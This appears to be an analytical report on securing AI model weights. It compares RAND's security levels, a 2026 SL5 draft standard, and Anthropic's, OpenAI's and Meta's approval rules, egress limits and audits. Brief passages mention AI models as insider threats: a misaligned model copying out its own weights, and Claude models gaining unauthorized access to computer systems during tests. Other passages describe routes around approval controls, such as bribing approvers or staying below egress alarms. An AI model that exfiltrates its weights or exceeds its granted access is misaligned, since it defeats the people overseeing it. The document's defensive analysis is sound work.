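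SL2 adds stricter rules for sensitive interactions, which include changes to security settings and direct access to weights. Employees must connect through the internal network and use a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. They must use the key again for each interaction, or at least after a short period, such as a minute. The system keeps the record in a log that accepts new entries but not edits.

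These measures make a stolen password much less useful. But the people with access can include the full development team, and a researcher is allowed to copy the weights to another server without anyone's approval, as long as the copy has the same protections. A bank branch run this way would have good locks and a camera, but its head teller would hold both the key and the combination. RAND acknowledges that SL2 doesn't address insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

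### What needs approval at SL3

RAND's rules at SL3 differ by action:

| Action | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Updating sensitive code | At least two people |
| Copying the full weights | Multiple people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer |
| Other sensitive actions, including research access to the weights | Security staff, who review the action before it runs |
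| Answering an ordinary user's request | Nobody |

In RAND's detailed SL3 benchmark, the "multiparty authorization" item covers only updates to sensitive code, so it does not require two people to approve each researcher's access. RAND's overview suggests a broader requirement because it lists multiparty authorization among the protections for sensitive interactions, which include direct access to weights. Research access depends mainly on the restricted interfaces described earlier, limits on how many people may use them, and security review.

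Suppose a researcher wants to run a new script beside the weights in an environment that limits output. She needs current permission to use that environment, because RAND doesn't allow anyone persistent access. Security staff then review the action, which RAND expects may cause a significant delay. RAND doesn't say how many reviewers must agree or what they should check, and it doesn't require a second researcher to judge whether the script makes sense. At least two people must approve any change to the code that enforces the output limit.

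This division is reasonable if the output limit works, since the limit protects the weights even when a reviewer misjudges a script. A flaw in the code that enforces the limit could expose the whole model, so that code deserves the stricter rule. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the two approvals. An engineer might otherwise force a change through with a special command, edit the files directly, or exploit a known flaw in the approval system.

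RAND does not specify whether the author of a code change can count as one of the two approvers. If the author counts, only one other person has to approve the change, as with most code at Google. A developer should require approval from two people other than the author, at least for code that could release the full weights.

For full copies, the approvers must set the number of copies in advance, and every copy must stay within the access control system. The executive's involvement makes it harder for a small team to arrange a copy without senior management knowing. But RAND doesn't require the approvers to have different managers, so a chief information security officer and two direct reports would satisfy its wording, although they would break the payment-card industry's rule for key custodians.

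SL3 also includes an insider threat program. Employees with access to weights or sensitive systems undergo extensive screening every six months, and all employees learn how to report suspicious behavior. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of cases that led to convictions for stealing information. In almost 40 percent of them, people had noticed concerning behavior before the arrest. This suggests colleagues can sometimes detect a dishonest insider whom an approver would miss, but in most of the cases they either noticed nothing or nobody recorded what they noticed.

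### The dispute over how many people may have access

Starting at SL3, RAND limits how many people may have each of three kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code in an output-limited environment, 50 may work directly with weights on an isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights.

If a thief has a 2 percent chance of controlling each account, as assumed earlier, the chance of controlling at least one is 87 percent for the group of 100 and still 33 percent for the group of 20.

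RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer aggressively reduced that number, for instance to the low tens. Others said such a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND responds that more restrictive interfaces can make the choice between security and productivity much easier.

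That seems right for researchers whose output is limited, because adding a person does little harm if the total everyone can take out stays fixed. The separate cap on total output is especially important here because RAND allows 100 people this access, twice the number of accounts in its quota example. Restrictive interfaces don't help with people who can copy the full weights, since their job is to move the whole file. The low cap on the number of people is easier to justify for this group, and approving each copy matters even more.

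The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures could already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture, so the stricter approval rules at SL4 and SL5 have weaker expert support than the rules at lower levels.

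### SL4 adds a waiting period and protects the power to refuse

At SL4, RAND calls for at least 24 hours between the proposal and final approval of a change to the weight interface's code. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. The delay gives people who weren't asked to approve the change a chance to see and block it.

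How much this helps depends on whether anyone looks at the proposed change. If five colleagues each have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing a malicious change, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. That chance may be close to zero if the attacker proposes the change on a holiday, so a developer would do better to count only working hours. RAND lists no exception for urgent repairs, so during an outage engineers would have to restore an earlier version that had already passed review, or wait.

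SL4 also requires guards and digital systems to control every physical route to the protected machines, so that neither one person nor two together can reach them "without further approval or validation". This is stricter than dual control of a bank vault, which two colluding custodians can open. But a guard or an electronic system could provide the additional check, and a guard who confirms two people's identities may not know why they want to enter.

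RAND proposes protecting the monitoring logs from administrators with hardware that makes the logs impossible to edit, such as a one-way data connection to a separate network. This would prevent an administrator who approves a false request from removing the evidence.

RAND gives the security team a veto over decisions about products, networks and working conditions that might weaken security, even commercially important ones. This bears on whether an approver is free to refuse. Employees are also told whom to notify if they suspect illegitimate access, including the FBI if a senior company official is involved. An approver under pressure from the chief executive would therefore have someone outside the company to tell. RAND also wants developers to vet investors, who might otherwise pressure staff to weaken protections.

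Adding approvers isn't enough to move a developer up a level, because RAND also asks for independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. An approval system that runs on one set of software is at most one layer, however many people must approve a request.

### SL5 takes power away from groups as well

SL5 should withstand attackers who can afford to corrupt several people. Thiergart and colleagues describe operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with $1 billion could offer five approvers $10 million each and spend 5 percent of the budget.

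For models in service, RAND therefore prefers the tamper-resistant device described earlier. An attacker gains little by corrupting the approvers, because no group of people can make the device release the weights. For training and some research, where using such a device may not be feasible, RAND would keep the weights on a completely isolated network. Nobody may interact with the system without other trusted, authorized people present, and multiple people must review and approve any information before it leaves.

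These approvals matter because the limit on outgoing data is fairly generous for smaller models. RAND allows up to 50 GB to leave the isolated network each month, the same as the fifty researchers' combined quotas in the earlier example. At that rate, a 1 TB model compressed to 250 GB could again leave in five months. But each storage device may hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, or 10 GB in this example, so a thief would need 25 devices and would have to get each one past several approvers. For a model ten times as large, the theft would take more than four years under the same monthly limit.

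RAND's two rules on emergencies are the strictest at any of its security levels. Under the first, nobody can recover a lost key or escalate a request for access without one, so the developer can lose a model. Under the second, staff may not break security policy to restore service, even if that prolongs an outage. They may not, for instance, connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault.

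RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a similar assessment of current best practice and warns that, on the present course, developers will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate much of AI research. The task force, whose members include Thiergart and colleagues, wants US developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

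### The 2026 draft standard

The task force's March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and supplements NIST's general catalog of security controls, so later versions may close some of its gaps. Its dual authorization rule still goes further than RAND's for everyday work. RAND has security staff review research access, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models.

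At least one of the two must be a custodian from the highest of five personnel tiers. Custodians undergo interviews, reference checks and intensive monitoring, and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. But the draft requires only that a custodian participate. If the custodian makes the request, the approver could be from a lower tier, perhaps even the custodian's subordinate. A developer should add a rule against this.

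The custodians also control physical access. A custodian must continuously escort anyone else who enters the most protected rooms, including people from the second-highest tier, and someone must log what the visitor does. Double doors prevent one person from slipping in behind another.

Custodians undergo new screening every 13 months, less than half as often as RAND recommends for people with access at SL3. Continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference. Given the limits of private vetting, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether SL5 would require government involvement.

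The draft's strongest provisions cover administrators who run the machines. It calls for AI chips that control access to their own memory, so that even an administrator with full privileges on the host computer can't read the weights. The chips should also reject unsigned code. Current products don't meet these requirements, and chip makers need years to design the features.

Someone still has to decide which code to sign and who may approve requests. Because the draft lets each developer define which actions need dual authorization, a developer could follow its wording and still allow one administrator to edit the list of approvers. The developer's chief security officer or a site manager also certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

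The draft's threat model also includes AI models as insiders, because a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Under the draft, models may write and run experiments only in confined environments away from the weights. The draft postpones other measures specific to this threat, including any rule on whether an AI model can act as an approver.

### Administrators, emergencies and ideas

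Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum partly fills the gap on administrators. It requires two or more administrators to cooperate on security-critical tasks, which would naturally include changing the approver list. It also recommends dividing duties so that no single team can carry out an operation with broad effects, which suggests that the cooperating administrators should come from different teams. The advice is a starting point based largely on what member companies already do, and the Forum says it may not suit every firm or situation.

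*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, similarly argues that all interfaces to the weights should resist "unilateral modification", even by insiders. The essay also suggests that people who can undermine nationally important systems alone may need special protection. Bodyguards would help if someone threatened such a person, but removing the power to act alone would also protect the systems if that person were dishonest.

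NIST advises organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization when they must respond immediately to protect public or environmental safety. This advice fits a rule that lets one person stop a dangerous model but requires several to release its weights. It doesn't support skipping approval just because a service is down, unless the outage endangers people. NIST doesn't specify how to relax dual authorization in an emergency or later review what happened, and Thiergart and colleagues repeat the advice without adding a procedure.

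Approval rules can also conflict with secrecy inside a company. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to the techniques used to build models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. An employee can reveal such a technique in conversation, which an approval system cannot prevent. As their main defense, they propose compartmentalization, which reduces how many people know a whole project, and they expect developers to use it alongside suitable protection for the weights.

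Compartmentalization can leave a developer without a suitable approver. If only six people know why an experiment needs certain weights, and all six work on it, the developer can't find an approver who both understands the request and has no stake in the result. One solution is to admit one researcher from another project to the compartment as a permanent reviewer. This adds another person who could leak the technique, but that risk is probably worth taking for requests that could release a whole model.

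### Answers to the five questions

The standards are most detailed on how many people must approve a request and least detailed on whether those people can make a real decision. RAND calls for giving reviewers time and protecting the security team's power to refuse, but it doesn't specify what information approvers should see or how a developer should test whether approvers catch bad requests. An empty cell in this comparison means that the guidance gives no specific answer.

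| Question | RAND, SL3 to SL5 | Thiergart and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | NIST's dual authorization control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | A key executive among those approving full copies; security staff review sensitive actions | At least one top-tier custodian takes part in weight operations | Privileged administrators, with duties split across teams | Authorized individuals, with rotation to consider |
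| How many must approve? | At least two for sensitive code; "multiple" for full copies and for data leaving an isolated network | Two | Two or more | Two |
| Who controls the approval system? | Nobody may bypass code approval; hardware protects the logs | Chips block the host's administrators; no specific rule for the approver list | Two or more administrators together, for security-critical tasks | |
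| What happens in an emergency? | At SL5, no key recovery and no breach of policy to restore service | | | Consider the risk when safety requires an immediate response |
| How does approval stay meaningful? | At SL4, 24 hours to review interface code and a veto for the security team | | | |

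## What AI developers have committed to

RAND's levels and the later standards are recommendations, so whether a second person has to approve access to the weights depends largely on what each developer chooses to do. Outsiders learn about this mostly from the developers' own statements, which are of four kinds:

- *A binding policy* is a rule the developer has promised to follow, at least until it amends the policy.
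- *A claim that a control is in place* describes how the developer says its systems work now. It can stop being true next year without anyone breaking a promise.
- *A plan* describes what the developer intends to build. A missed date may be embarrassing, but it breaks no rule.
- *An outside audit finding* reports what someone independent found when they checked.

A bank branch's manual might require two people to open the vault. The manager tells an examiner that both locks work and that the branch will add a time lock by spring. The examiner then tries the head teller's key alone, and the door stays shut. Of these, only the test gives an outsider much reason to trust the lock.

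Anthropic is worth studying in detail because it has published policies, claims and plans about its weights and described outside audits of its security.

### Anthropic's two-party control

In its 2023 blog post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argues that two-party control is necessary to secure advanced AI. It draws a comparison with banks, giving the example of vaults that need two people with two keys. It also cites review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and "finance tech (SOX)", a reference to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting.

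The design in the post is closer to a wire room than to a vault. Nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for temporary access and gives a business reason. Unlike a vault custodian, the coworker doesn't have to be present when the engineer uses it.

In 2023, Anthropic recommended multi-party authorization for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and was still putting it in place at the company. It also suggested that governments could require it of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from.

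By May 2025, Anthropic claimed to have multi-party authorization working for access to its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards around Claude Opus 4, the first model the company released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's standard for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

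Approval at the time of the request is better than a manager's yearly sign-off, because the approver can judge a specific need. But the ASL-3 report doesn't say who qualifies as the second party. A subordinate or a teammate with the same deadline would fit the published description. The report also describes only one approver besides the requester, which is too few for access that could release a whole model.

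Anthropic says the rule makes it less likely that the compromise of any one user account will expose the weights. This claim is modest and plausible, but it covers only hacked accounts and not theft by an engineer.

### Egress limits, code review and exceptions

The ASL-3 report describes limits on outgoing data, or egress, as the more unusual and experimental of Anthropic's new controls. The limits were preliminary in May 2025, and Anthropic expected to lower them until even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights undetected. The company gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take, although they can for RAND's examples. Building the limits had the immediate benefit of making Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems.

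Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes to code that handles weights or security, along with cryptographic signatures and a designated team for critical parts. Its AI model, Claude, helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Anthropic says this speeds up the second review when an already approved change gets a minor update.

These minor updates are riskier than they look. A thief could get a harmless change approved, then add a few harmful lines as a small correction. Claude may well catch this, and it can reread the same file many times without fatigue. But Anthropic also uses Claude heavily to write code, so the author and the reviewer may be the same model with the same blind spots. The ASL-3 report says that Claude augments human review, but doesn't specify whether its opinion can count as one of the required reviews.

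The report also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, which means some routes around the controls still existed in May 2025. Anthropic doesn't say how many or whether any led to the weights. A two-party rule with one forgotten exception might protect very little, since a thief could use that exception to avoid the rule.

### Insiders outside the 2025 standard

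The claim that two-party control was working came with a policy about which thieves the whole set of safeguards should stop. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, the company had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy covered criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but a footnote divided the employees into two groups:

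- *Basic insiders* have no access to systems that process model weights, either permanent or temporary. The standard covered them.
- *Sophisticated insiders* have permanent access to these systems or can request temporary access. The standard excluded them, along with insiders working for a state.

Anyone who can request access through the two-party system counts as a sophisticated insider under this definition, even if they know nothing about hacking. The standard's stated protections therefore did not cover theft by the people who use the approval system.

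Despite the exclusion, dishonest engineers at Anthropic still needed a second person's approval, which may have deterred many of them. But before releasing a model, the company didn't have to show that the safeguards would stop such engineers.

The May 2025 version widened this exclusion. Anthropic called the change to the footnote a minor revision and explained that the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An engineer bribed by a criminal gang, for example, was not explicitly excluded until May 14. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards that month, it said it would keep improving its defenses against more sophisticated insiders.

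Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. This reasoning doesn't work well for a bribed engineer, who could sell the weights to the criminals or terrorists the standard was meant to stop.

ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, a separate security level meant to stop insiders as well as cybercrime syndicates. Anthropic lists RAND's study among the guidance it would align with "where appropriate", but a model can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

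### The dispute over partner data centers

In November 2025 the exclusion became the center of a public argument. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many of their ordinary data centers, so copies of the weights are there.
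3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights.
5. So Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 14 change to the footnote dealt with the concern.

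A second reply from Anthropic's side called the scenario out of scope, because "insider" commonly means anyone with authorized access, which can include people at other companies. The writer also doubted that the cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

Habryka has the better case on the wording. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and most readers wouldn't expect that phrase to include a technician at Amazon. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. The Anthropic side disputed this and replied that people inside the company would outnumber those outside it. Part of the disagreement was over whether to count everyone who can reach the machines or only those with permission to access the weights. The footnote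 refers to access to the machines.

It is harder to judge whether a theft would work. A defender of the cloud companies pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot log in and read customers' data. Habryka replied that this doesn't rule out attacks on the hardware. The ASL-3 report requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including multi-party code review, protection against insiders, and access approval for model deployments. Those controls should make it hard for one technician to steal the weights. But because the partner operates the controls, they are less reassuring if its management orders the theft.

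Habryka didn't consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within a year, and an attempt might fail. He would have preferred an explicit exception in the policy for the major cloud companies, and asked for at least a clear definition of "insider". The second Anthropic writer agreed to push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

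### What the 2026 policy promises

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

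Anthropic's own promise for weights is to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, though the specific measures may change if they remain at least as robust. The policy's table of safeguards mentions "noteworthy security controls" but not two-party control, so Anthropic could replace two-party control with something it judged equally good. It would have to report any noteworthy change, generally in its next Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. This lets outsiders notice when an old claim is no longer true.

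Anthropic's more demanding measures are recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. For models that automate research, it also recommends that developers prevent even the insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, from using the model to cause catastrophic harm.

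This recommendation is close to what the 2025 standard left out, but Anthropic promises to follow it only in limited circumstances. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay development as needed until there was a strong argument that the risk was contained.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company has made almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models if it promises only to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as good. The objection is partly right for weight security, because Anthropic mostly decides for itself when stronger protections are necessary, but its promise not to weaken existing ones is still a real minimum.

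### Plans for monitoring insiders

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The most relevant goal is to reach an "eyes on everything" state for its AI development by January 1, 2027. Anthropic wants to keep central records of all critical work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behavior by insiders, whether people or AI models. Including models looks prudent, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

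This kind of monitoring could reveal patterns that an approver looking at a single request would miss, such as an engineer who asks a different colleague each time. It can also reveal a theft that two colluding employees both approved. But it helps only if someone acts on the warning before the weights are fully copied.

A second goal, due by July 2027, is to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements. In May 2026, Anthropic moved staff and money to this work and delayed the first phase of its more ambitious research projects from May to September. Anthropic also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. The ASL-3 report had presented egress limits as a step toward such networks, and RAND's highest security level relies on isolated networks for training. If Anthropic is right, developers will need another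 way to protect weights that researchers work on every day.

### A correction in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the company's protections and covers them in about two of its roughly 100 pages. It rates the risk that Anthropic's models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic had to revise this rating in its second report, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, had an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API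 key, a code that lets software use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April and contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

The two failures show that a developer can sincerely believe a control is in place when it isn't. They aren't evidence against two-party control, because the filters are a separate safeguard and an API key lets someone query a model without giving them the weights. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers of the February report had no way to know it needed correcting.

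### Anthropic's answers to the five questions

Anthropic's public statements answer some of the five design questions much better than others:

| Question | What Anthropic has stated | Kind of statement | What the ASL-3 report leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve? | A second party | Claim | Whether a subordinate or a teammate counts |
| How many must approve? | One person besides the requester | Claim | Whether a full copy needs more, and how large the pool is |
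| Who controls the approval system? | Extra reviews, signatures and named owners for important code | Claim | Who can edit the list of approvers or reset their credentials |
| What happens in an emergency? | Procedures and exercises for incidents involving weights | Policy in 2025 | Who may bypass the rule, and how often anyone does |
| How does approval stay meaningful? | A justification for each request | Claim | What the approver sees, and whether anyone tests approvers |

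Under the 2026 policy, staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. An approver whose manager presses them to approve a request can therefore report the pressure if it breaches the policy. The promise would be stronger if it also covered approvers who refuse a request without reporting anything.

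### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI explains more clearly than Anthropic how its system for access requests, AccessManager, chooses approvers. According to its 2024 post, a written policy names the approvers for each resource. But neither company says whether an approver may work for the requester, which matters more for independence than the software does. The post is also a claim about OpenAI's systems in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how they work today.

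VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier models to people "whose job function requires" it. This limits the number of people who could steal the weights, but if 200 engineers needed them for their work, Meta could keep its promise and each of the 200 could still copy them without anyone's approval. The promise is also hard to check from outside, because Meta decides what a job requires.

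### Secrecy or audited disclosure

Developers have a reasonable argument for withholding some of these details. Anthropic says it redacts its public roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. A thief who knows the approvers' names knows whom to bribe, and one who knows how much outgoing data triggers an alarm can keep the transfer below that amount.

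But secrecy does little to stop the insiders whom the 2025 standard excluded. Engineers who request access already know how the approval system works, and Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee. Secrecy therefore works mainly against outside attackers, and some facts that would help the public judge the control would be of little use to them. For example, a thief who learns that a full copy needs three approvals from different teams learns mostly that the theft would be difficult. IANA publishes its procedures for the internet's root key, including the PIN on the officers' cards, because the key's safety doesn't depend on keeping those details secret.

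Disclosure is riskier when it would reveal a weakness. If a developer publishes that one administrator can edit the list of approvers alone, thieves will look for that administrator, but if it keeps quiet, it has less reason to fix the problem. An independent auditor can reduce both risks by reporting the weakness privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing whether the developer made it.

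The strongest reason for an audit is that organizations are often wrong about their own controls. Anthropic didn't notice its classifier gap for eleven months. The NSA told Congress it had completed 34 of its 40 security measures, and auditors then found unlocked server racks.

Anthropic already uses outside checks, but none of those it describes would establish whether two-party control works. Anthropic says audits of its early ASL-3 design led to "important suggestions" but doesn't specify them. The yearly outside review in its 2026 policy covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so the review could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without testing anything in the report.

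The policy's external review of Risk Reports is much closer to what an outsider needs. Reviewers see everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. They publish their conclusions and judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. The independence rules are also stricter than any Anthropic has published for its approvers. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them must also have no close personal relationship with anyone there.

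This review has two limitations for weight security. It is mandatory only if a model can automate AI research and the public report omits information needed to assess the risk, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests it. Anthropic also chooses reviewers for their experience testing models for dangerous abilities, and they may not know how to look for an administrator who can bypass an approval. However, Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could give the security sections to a specialist.

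The 2025 policy described a more direct test, which was to sample cases and check whether the controls had worked. For two-party control, an auditor could pick 60 occasions when someone read the weights and look for a matching approval for each. If all 60 had one, the share of reads without approval would probably be below 5 percent. The auditor should pick the occasions from the storage system's records, because a list of approved requests would leave out anyone who bypassed the approval system.

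A sample like this shows whether a second person approved each request, but not whether they read it. The auditor would also need to submit some improper requests and see who approved them. The developer could then publish the results of both tests, the number of open exceptions, and the number of people who can request access, approve it or change the rules. A thief would learn little from these figures. Any audit creates another place where sensitive details might leak, but the auditor needs to see only the rules and the logs, not the weights.
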